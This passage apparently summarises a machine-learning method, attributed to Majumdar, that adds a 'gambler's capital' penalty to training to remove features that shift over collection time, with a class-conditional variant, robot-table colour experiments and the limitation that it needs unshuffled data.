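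Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the gambler's average capital. A feature that reveals the time of day increases that capital, so training tends to remove it.

This penalty compares features rather than risks. Its basic form ignores the labels, so it has the same weakness as feature matching when one class becomes more common during data collection. A second form, for changes in how each class looks, compares features within each class and avoids this problem. Majumdar reports that the method works in numerical experiments and in a simulation where a robot learns from demonstrations at tables of slightly different colours, then has to work at tables of very different colours.

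The method does not need domain labels, but it needs the data in its original order, so it cannot work on a shuffled dataset.
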